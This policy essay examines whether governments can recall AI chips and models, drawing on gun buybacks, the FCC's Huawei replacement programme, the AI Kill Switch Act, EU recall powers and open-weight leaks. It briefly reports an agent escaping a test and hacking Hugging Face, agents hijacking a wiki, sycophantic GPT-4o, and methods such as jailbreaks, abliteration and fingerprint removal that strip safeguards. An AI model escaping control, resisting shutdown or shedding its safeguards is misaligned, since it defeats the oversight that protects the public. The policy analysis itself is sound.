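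Nobody knows what share of the banned guns New Zealand recovered. COLFO's *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, a press release from a gun owners' lobby, cites the auditor's estimate that the country had between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns. Police dealt with more than 55,000, so the low figure was clearly too low. If the high figure is right, the scheme reached only 26%. The opposition National Party complained in *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent* that customs and police recorded imported guns differently and that police never reconciled the two sets of records. Both groups opposed the government, but the auditor also found that a lack of data made compliance hard to measure. New Zealand opened a national gun register only in 2023.

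Voluntary buybacks have a worse record. A 2021 study by the economists Toshio Ferrazares, Joseph Sabia and Mark Anderson found no evidence that gun buybacks in American cities reduced gun crime. An owner can sell a gun they no longer want and keep or buy others, and an owner of old AI chips could do the same.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The closest case to AI chips is an American programme, known as "rip and replace", to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from telephone and internet networks. Companies owned the equipment, it did useful work, and the government objected to it on security grounds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, reimburses smaller carriers for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment.

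The programme ran short of money almost at once. Carriers' first requests in 2022 came to $5.6 billion, about three times the expected $1.8 billion, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). The FCC approved $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so each eligible carrier with up to two million customers received 39.5% of its approved costs. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the agency repaid the loan in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies. The public still bore the cost, because auction proceeds normally go to the Treasury.

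According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects (42%) by June 2026, five weeks after the main deadline and almost four years after the FCC approved their applications. The FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, or 30% of the approved costs. Full funding seems to have helped a great deal, since only 13 projects were complete the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

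The 42% figure understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment is gone, because a project counts as finished only when the replacement is also in place. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order extending deadlines, describes one rural cooperative that had removed all its old equipment but still had months of work left on the new network. Other carriers cannot remove anything until the replacement works. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, was waiting for overdue software before switching over because it can't run its old and new networks at the same time.

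Of the carriers that sent the FCC progress reports in the spring, 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% lacked workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% had problems with permits or site access. AI demand is now one cause of the equipment shortages. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) extended one carrier's deadline to March 2027, partly because a supplier needed up to 12 months to deliver equipment that data-centre builders were also buying. A programme to replace AI chips would compete for the same power equipment and network parts.

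A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't put things right must repay everything it received, but in practice the FCC's penalties have been small. It proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that refused to let inspectors into two sites. Texas 10, a carrier, certified that it had disposed of its equipment but could not confirm this for some items, and it paid $10,000 to settle with the FCC. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports a similar settlement for $11,000. Each sum is less than half the release price of one H100. Regulators would need stronger penalties to stop a company from reporting a working chip as scrap and selling it.

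### How the FCC reached equipment it had already approved

Almost any product that emits radio energy needs the FCC's approval before a company can sell it in the United States. In November 2022 the agency stopped approving equipment on its Covered List of products that American authorities consider a security risk, including Huawei's telecoms equipment and Hikvision's surveillance cameras. But it left earlier approvals in place, so companies could keep importing and selling models registered before the ban. A Washington think tank later told the FCC that these were often functionally identical to the banned ones. The EU's exemption for older high-risk AI systems has the same weakness.

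The FCC (2025) closed part of the gap with a procedure that took effect on 26 December 2025. It lets the agency ban further imports and sales of equipment it has already approved, "without affecting continued operation or use". The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) first applied the procedure in June, to equipment that had joined the Covered List by the end of 2024.

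The FCC's ban began ten days after its official publication. Trade groups had asked for a longer transition to cover goods in transit, existing stock and signed contracts. The FCC refused because it thought a long delay would encourage importers to flood the market first, as gun makers did before the 1986 machine-gun freeze. It also refused to pay users to replace their equipment or to exempt spare parts, saying that exempting parts would defeat the purpose of the ban. Small installers of Hikvision cameras received no compensation, although they had told the agency that they held stock worth between $28,000 and $500,000, and one had said that the brand provided all its revenue.

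People who already own the equipment can keep using it indefinitely. They may find it harder to repair, and the FCC has separate limits on modifying old devices. In October 2026 the FCC granted the first waiver allowing changes to the hardware of an exempt robot, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Permanent rules for exempt equipment were still pending. Hikvision has challenged the FCC's power to limit old approvals, and a federal appeals court has not yet decided the case.

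The FCC has dealt with equipment already in use only through its replacement programme, which pays for removal. Its import and sales ban costs much less, but only stops the stock of exempt equipment from growing. Regulators could do the same for chips by banning further sales of older designs that lack a required security feature. Such a ban would have little effect on H100s already in data centres, but companies could no longer buy new ones to add to them.

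### What buying back AI chips would cost

Suppose a government wants to deal with 100,000 H100-equivalents that small owners keep outside monitored sites. It could buy the chips, or pay the owners to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as Scher and colleagues suggest for small clusters. Used chips have no official market price, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- A used H100 costs $20,000, about 60% of its release price.
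- Each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.3 kilowatts.
- Space and cooling cost $200 per kilowatt a month, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- Moving a chip costs $1,000.

Space then comes to $3,120 a year for each chip and electricity to about $910, or roughly $4,000 in total.

| Option for 100,000 chips | First year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy them | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
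| Pay for the move and all hosting costs | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Pay for the move and a quarter of hosting costs | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

Many owners might accept the smallest subsidy, since they already pay for space and electricity and would keep their chips. Hosting also keeps the computing power in use. But if used H100s sold for less than $13,000, buying them would be cheaper than paying all hosting costs for three years.

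A government could also recover much of the purchase price by reselling the chips to operators of monitored sites. Australia and New Zealand destroyed the guns they bought, but a chip is still useful to an owner the government trusts. Resale at 80% of the purchase price would cut the net cost to $0.4 billion. Administration would add little, since the roughly NZ$570 that New Zealand spent on administration per gun is less than 3% of the price of a used H100.

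Buybacks are difficult because there are so many chips. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to about 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, companies sold around 82,000 a day. At $20,000 each, a $2 billion buyback would remove little more than one day's sales, and buying the whole stock would cost about $1 trillion. A buyback makes sense only for chips that a government particularly wants to move, and only if the sellers can't spend the money on new chips outside the rules.

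### Which owners would hand chips over

High return rates seem to need an organiser who knows who the owners are, prompt and fair payment, a usable substitute and a credible penalty. Samsung had most of these, but recalls of cheap household goods often have no organiser who knows who the owners are. Carriers in the Huawei programme went years without full payment, and many still cannot get the substitute on time.

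| Holder | Does the government know who they are? | Would payment work? | Is there a substitute? | Is the penalty credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud firms | Yes | Rarely, because the chips earn too much | Newer chips, if available | Yes |
| Universities | Mostly, from grant and purchasing records | Yes, if it covers the full cost | Rented computing | Yes, through research grants |
| Small resellers | Partly | Only if it matches the market price | Other products to sell | Only if sales records are good |
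| Holders of smuggled chips in China | No | Only above the Chinese market price | Rented or Chinese-made chips | No |

Large cloud firms could comply with a recall or buyback most easily, but they have the least need to give up their chips, which already sit in sites that inspectors could monitor. Buying out the five largest American owners would cost around $700 billion if they still hold about 71% of the chip stock. Registering and inspecting those chips would achieve more at far lower cost.

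Universities are better candidates for a buyback. A laboratory with 32 ageing H100s could exchange them for $640,000 of computing time on a monitored cluster. The government would have to pay in full up front, since a laboratory that got only 39.5% of the cost, as the carriers did, would probably keep using its own machines. Researchers might also object to doing confidential work on someone else's computers.

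Resellers hold chips only briefly, so a slow scheme would miss their stock. New Zealand bought dealers' stock at cost when they could not return it to the manufacturer, which removed the incentive to sell it quickly. The FCC paid nothing and relied on short notice. For chips, a government could freeze sales on the day it announced the scheme and buy the remaining stock at the price on each dealer's invoice. Dealers without a genuine invoice would get nothing, which would discourage them from buying smuggled chips.

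Paying for smuggled chips would be risky even where officials could reach the holders. A guaranteed price would limit smugglers' losses and could finance their next shipment. Australia's new gun buyback addresses this by compensating only lawful owners, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. People with illegal guns can surrender them without payment under a permanent amnesty. A similar amnesty for chips could work for a company in Malaysia or the United States that discovered it had bought diverted chips and feared prosecution. It would offer nothing to a company in China, where holding the chips is legal.

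## Can a released model be taken back?

Whether a government can take back a model depends on where its weights are, because someone who returns a file, unlike someone who returns a chip, can keep a copy. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from every user within hours, as Anthropic did under a government order in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own download page, and other companies can stop distributing or running the model, but nobody can retrieve the copies people have already made.

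### Who could carry out an order

| Who receives the order | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Switch off the model, or one of its features, for every user | Nothing, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Delete its own files and stop issuing new versions | Every copy already downloaded |
| Hosting site such as Hugging Face | Delete the files and any copies it recognises | Other sites and file-sharing networks |
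| Cloud company | Stop offering the model as a service | Customers who load the weights onto rented machines themselves |
| Business with the model in its product | Switch to another model | Everyone else's use |
| Private holder | Delete the copy | Any copy the holder keeps or has passed on |

A model can be in several of these rows at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and also offered R1 through its own app. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order did not affect the weights, and Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud services in the same week.

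### Switching off two hosted models

Providers of hosted models routinely withdraw versions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering and began restoring the previous version three days later.

The largest withdrawal under a government order came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either one, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

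According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Every user got the repaired version, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have ensured.

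The order may have done little to limit access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But if its tests are right, the government took a hosted model away from its users while people could still download one that could write the same exploit.

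The order also had a weak legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Export law would be even weaker against open weights, because American rules generally exempt published software and technology.

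### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that in the June episode Washington had to use "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a power specifically for such emergencies.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. It covers a company only if the computing power used to develop the system is worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

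Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to require these companies to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. DHS would also have to consider a graduated scale of responses, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is:

- slowing the system, restricting access to it or giving it less computing power
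- disabling one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version

An emergency order would work as follows:

1. An incident occurs outside structured testing. It counts if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability or action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage.
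2. The company reports the incident within 15 days of learning about it.
3. DHS consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders a proportionate response. The company must preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and DHS must check.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider but must obey in the meantime. If DHS does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

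A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would be crippling for a company that only just met the revenue test, because it would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system. A company that earned $10 billion a year from the system would take in about $27 million a day and could afford to pay the fine while it fought the order, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

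The bill would probably not have covered the two incidents its sponsors cite. At the time of one, the June shutdown, Fable 5 was three days old, so it had no revenue to count from the previous calendar year unless DHS treated all of Anthropic's models as one system. DHS would also have to find that an incident had occurred, and a newly discovered way around safeguards may not be one.

The second incident involved an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the press release for the bill, says that the act addresses both incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems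 that a company offers to others. The draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the mismatch. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped, since the bill defines structured testing as taking place in a controlled environment, but the model would still have been unreleased.

The bill would not cover a developer that only publishes weights. It could cover a cloud company that earns enough from hosting someone else's open-weight model, but an order would stop only that company's service. DHS must consider how companies make their weights available when it updates its definitions each year, so it might try to include publishers, even though they could not stop people from using existing copies.

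At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it does not pass, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January in the new Congress, where Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, will be one of the House majority's leaders.

### The EU's power to recall a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that providers of general-purpose models "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

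The conditions for a recall are loose. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding instead of going further. It seems likely to start with dialogue, since Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, prefers to begin with technical discussions and would keep recall for serious cases.

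So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In early September OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a wiki. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (TNW) noted that the Commission had announced no enforcement step in response.

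On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office sent them to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. By early December, the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall.

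Nobody has tested what a recall would mean for open weights. The act defines recalling an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but has no separate definition for models. Article 93 applies to providers, not to hosting sites. A developer could delete its files and prohibit use in the EU, but it could not disable copies that others hold. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, but Europeans could avoid Meta's access checks by downloading copies that other users had uploaded. National authorities can separately make businesses withdraw AI systems that use a model, which would be more effective against commercial products.

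### What happened when developers removed weights

Meta made the first large attempt to recover leaked weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it offered to approved researchers for non-commercial work. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

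Meta sent copyright takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face. American law protects hosting sites from copyright liability if they remove material promptly after a notice, so sites usually comply without deciding whether the claim is valid. GitHub took down a popular script for downloading the weights. Whether copyright protects model weights is still unsettled, so a developer might lose if a host contested its claim.

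Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had released software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford University team had fine-tuned the smallest version into an assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. Stanford soon took down its online demo of Alpaca, citing costs and safety, but left the code and training data online, and others used them to make their own versions. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so recovering the first version no longer mattered much.

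Meta's restrictions did influence businesses. The licence for the first LLaMA prohibited commercial use. In April 2023, a group led by the company Together began the RedPajama project to build a similar model that companies could lawfully use.

Some developers later tried to withdraw models that they had published on purpose:

- Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within about a day, explaining that they had missed a required toxicity test. Other people had already copied the files and uploaded them again, as the model's licence allowed.
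- Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a reason. Researchers at Stanford had found child abuse images in the dataset behind it and had urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Volunteers put up a mirror that has since served millions of downloads.
- Google removed its Gemma model from its AI Studio website around 1 November 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

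Deleting Stable Diffusion from Runway's page also broke programs that fetched the model from there by name. Their users had to find the new address, and anyone determined to misuse the model would have to do the same.

The French developer Mistral did not try to take back an unreleased model after someone leaked a compressed version of it in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the file was genuine and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company.

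### How fast copies spread

Even large models can be copied quickly. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second can download them in about 19 minutes, so a model that stays online for an afternoon could reach thousands of people.

Modified versions of a model can soon be downloaded more than the original. One week after DeepSeek released R1, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reported that developers had created more than 500 derivative models on the site, which together had 2.5 million downloads. That was five times as many as R1's official versions had, so about five-sixths of the downloads came from pages that would have stayed up if the official ones had been deleted. Download counts include automated repeats and are a poor measure of how many people used a model, but they show which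 pages users were getting it from.

The number of derivative models keeps growing for years after release. Meta said in December 2024 that Hugging Face held more than 85,000 derivatives of its Llama models, over five times as many as at the start of that year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads and describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress and repackage other developers' models. An order to withdraw a model would have to reach these intermediaries too.

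A hosting site could find some of these copies automatically by calculating a fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and then delete every file whose hash matches the original's. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its numbers and therefore its hash. Sites could also compare the weights directly, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays numerically close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to work out which models were derived from which. Comparing weights would not identify a model that someone had encrypted before uploading it.

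Licence records on Hugging Face can be unreliable. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and found that licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models, often in breach of the original terms. If a developer reserved the right to withdraw its model, the licences on later versions might omit that right.

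### Private copies

A regulator can make a company delete a model if it knows the company has one. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built from its customers' images and to tell outside companies to do the same. In both cases the FTC knew which company had the models, the company had a lot to lose by lying, and the models were not public.

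A government could give similar orders to businesses that use a banned open-weight model. Employees, customers and auditors might notice if a large company ignored the order. An individual with a copy on a home computer has far less reason to comply, and the government would not know whom to ask. Even a cooperative person could not prove that no copy remained on an old drive. Shutting off hardware would not help much either, because many of these models can run on consumer graphics cards, which no regulator can switch off.

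### Whether blocking hosts and cloud companies is worth the cost

People who favour withdrawal can argue that it would reduce a model's use even if some copies survived. Most users get their models from a few sites and will not search file-sharing networks for one. The largest open-weight models also need expensive servers with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so many users depend on cloud companies to run them. If these sites and cloud companies dropped a dangerous model, it could largely disappear from schools, offices and consumer products. It would also stop receiving the improvements developers make to popular models.

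How much withdrawing a model would reduce harm depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model to make fake nude images, and 20 skilled criminals would use it for cyberattacks. If a ban stopped 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, 9,000 casual abusers would give up and 18 criminals would carry on. Withdrawal would therefore reduce abuse that many people commit because it is easy, but would do little against skilled attackers.

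Casual abuse through public sites is common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find but did not keep them off mainstream sites, partly because it applied only to Civitai.

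An agreement among Western hosts to remove a model would not cover hosts elsewhere, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, a large Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face. Users can also easily get around a national block. Hugging Face has been inaccessible in China since 2023, but developers there can still get its models from mirror sites.

Much of the burden of a withdrawal would fall on lawful users. Businesses would have to retest their products with another model, and researchers could no longer repeat published experiments or study the withdrawn model's flaws. Constitutional protection for speech may also limit what American officials can order publishers to remove. Withdrawal is easier to justify when a model poses a specific danger that its replacements do not. The June order against Fable 5, a model the government could withdraw, would have been hard to justify on that basis if Anthropic's comparison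 with other models is right.

### The 2024 advice to monitor open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, conducted the US government's most thorough review of the question. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights of the most capable models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it against set thresholds, and keep the ability to act if models crossed them.

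Official policy has since moved towards promoting open weights. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and that July his administration told agencies in its AI Action Plan to encourage open models. Open models have also become much more capable. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, but its 2026 estimate is about four months.

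Monitoring gives officials limited warning, and the smaller gap between hosted and open-weight models shortens it. Officials cannot undo a release, so their best warning comes from the leading hosted models, which show what open-weight models will probably be able to do soon. A one-year gap would give officials time to test a hosted model, set a threshold and apply it before anyone published comparable weights. With a four-month gap, they would need most of that process ready in advance.

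An American threshold would also bind only some of the leading developers, since many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The EU can pressure foreign developers that want to sell in Europe, and its first information requests reached companies in Asia. But a Chinese developer with little European business could ignore a recall, and Europeans could still download its weights from a site in China.

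## What can still be limited once weights are public?

Nobody can retrieve the weights of a published model, but governments can still restrict what people do with them. They can cap further training, limit how many copies run at once and hold businesses responsible for the models in their products. They can also prepare for the harm the models might cause. Most of these measures work better against large organisations than against a few people with a small cluster. Safeguards against small groups have to be built into the model before release, and the ones developers have tried so far are fairly weak.

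### A cap on further training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most specific limit. It counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Without that definition, a company could take an old model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, describe further training as a new run, and use up to the treaty's general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the post-training limit.

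Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which would have public weights by the time a treaty began. They accept that governments can't stop people from using those models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. Under their proposed treaty, training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

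The cap would block the kind of training that has recently produced large jumps in ability. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or six times the cap, to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. The estimated cost of that training was around $1 million.

Post-training has also improved models' hacking skills. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 in August 2026 on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack hardened software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. If Z.ai used as much computation as DeepSeek did for R1, which seems likely, the treaty would have banned the post-training run.

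The cap would be hard to enforce on small clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most that could stay unregistered, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 72 days on the draft's assumptions.

### What much smaller training runs can do

People can change a model substantially with far less computation than the cap allows. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington gave an existing open-weight model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the ability to reason at length:

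1. They collected 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 of them, according to *s1* (2025).
2. They had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each question.
3. They trained Qwen on the results for 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars.
4. When the new model, called s1, tried to stop reasoning too early, they suppressed the stop signal and inserted the word "Wait", so that it carried on. Its accuracy improved as it reasoned for longer.

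Using the draft treaty's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100, the training took:

16 × 1,560 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The cap is 4,000 times higher than this, and even the level at which a developer would need approval is 400 times higher.

This run was so cheap partly because Google had already paid to develop the ability that s1 copied. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The cap would make it hard to develop a new ability through large-scale training, but it would do little to stop people from distilling an ability that a stronger model already has. Under the full treaty, nobody could legally train stronger models, so there would eventually be nothing new to copy. A government that adopted only the cap would lack that protection.

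Removing safeguards takes even less computation, so little that no cap on computation could prevent it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough. A technique called abliteration requires no training. People identify the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit it out of the weights. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss have appeared since its release in August 2025.

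### How many chips it takes to run a model

A chip can run a model efficiently only if the weights fit in its fast memory, or in the combined memory of several linked chips. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers often store parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes, but users can compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. A model with one trillion parameters then needs:

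10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so seven can hold the model's weights and leave 60 GB for the text the model is processing. Seven is well below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. The table applies the same calculation to two large open-weight models, leaving out the working space.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
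|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB, 5 chips | 753 GB, 10 chips | 1,506 GB, 19 chips |
| Trillion-parameter example | 1 trillion | 500 GB, 7 chips | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 2,000 GB, 25 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB, 18 chips | 2,800 GB, 35 chips | 5,600 GB, 70 chips |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is slightly too large to fit under the threshold. Forkast puts its published weights at 1.4 TB, which matches the 4-bit figure. Compressing them to 3 bits would reduce the total to 1,050 GB, which would fit on 14 chips, but the model would probably make more mistakes.

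Owners can also keep most of a model in a server's ordinary memory, which the treaty does not count. This is slow, but less so for the many large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. At 4 bits each, these take up 20 GB, so a server that can read 400 GB a second from ordinary memory could write at most 20 tokens a second. That is too slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one person.

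The memory limit restricts training GLM-5.3 more than running it. Training all its parameters takes several times as much memory as running it, which rules out a cluster of 16 H100s. But training only a small add-on, with the compressed original left unchanged, would fit on that cluster.

Controls on large clusters therefore limit how many copies of a model can run, but they don't prevent someone from running one. Running 10,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model, perhaps for a huge fraud scheme, would take 70,000 H100s at a site that inspectors could monitor. But one copy can handle many requests at once, and some crimes need little computing. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

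### Checks by cloud companies

Most people who want to run many copies of a released model will rent chips. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips a customer uses and roughly whether the chips are training a model or running one. It usually can't see which model a customer has loaded without inspecting the customer's data. Governments could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities, report unusually large jobs and close the accounts of people who misuse a model. Gomes suggests making computing providers liable if they do not check their customers carefully enough.

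Experience with export controls suggests that buyers can easily get around these checks through intermediaries. In 2024 Reuters examined Chinese procurement documents and found that at least 11 organisations had sought access to restricted American chips or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud, which they reached through Chinese resellers. A rule that covers only the direct customer would miss such buyers, so resellers would need the same duties.

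Cloud checks also matter less as small models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. People who can wait that long won't need to rent chips.

### Tracing derivative models

If someone uses a modified model to cause harm, investigators may want to know which model it came from and who changed it. The simplest source is a provenance record, such as the "model tree" that Hugging Face displays for each model. The tree for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. But the site relies largely on uploaders to name the original model, so people who want to hide a model's origin can leave it out.

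A developer can also fingerprint a model before release by training it to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question can then test a suspicious service without seeing its weights. In 2024 Xu and colleagues added such fingerprints to 11 language models and found that they generally survived later fine-tuning. But in 2025 Nasery and colleagues deliberately attacked ten fingerprinting methods and got past all of them while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints can therefore identify a business that copied a model carelessly, but they are poor evidence against a skilled criminal.

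Tracing also does not stop anyone from using a model. Its main value is that it helps governments and courts hold identifiable companies responsible.

### Limits on commercial use

Businesses are easier to restrict than private users. A developer can limit their use of a model through a licence, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A government can ban a model from products sold in its territory, or make companies pay for the harm their products cause.

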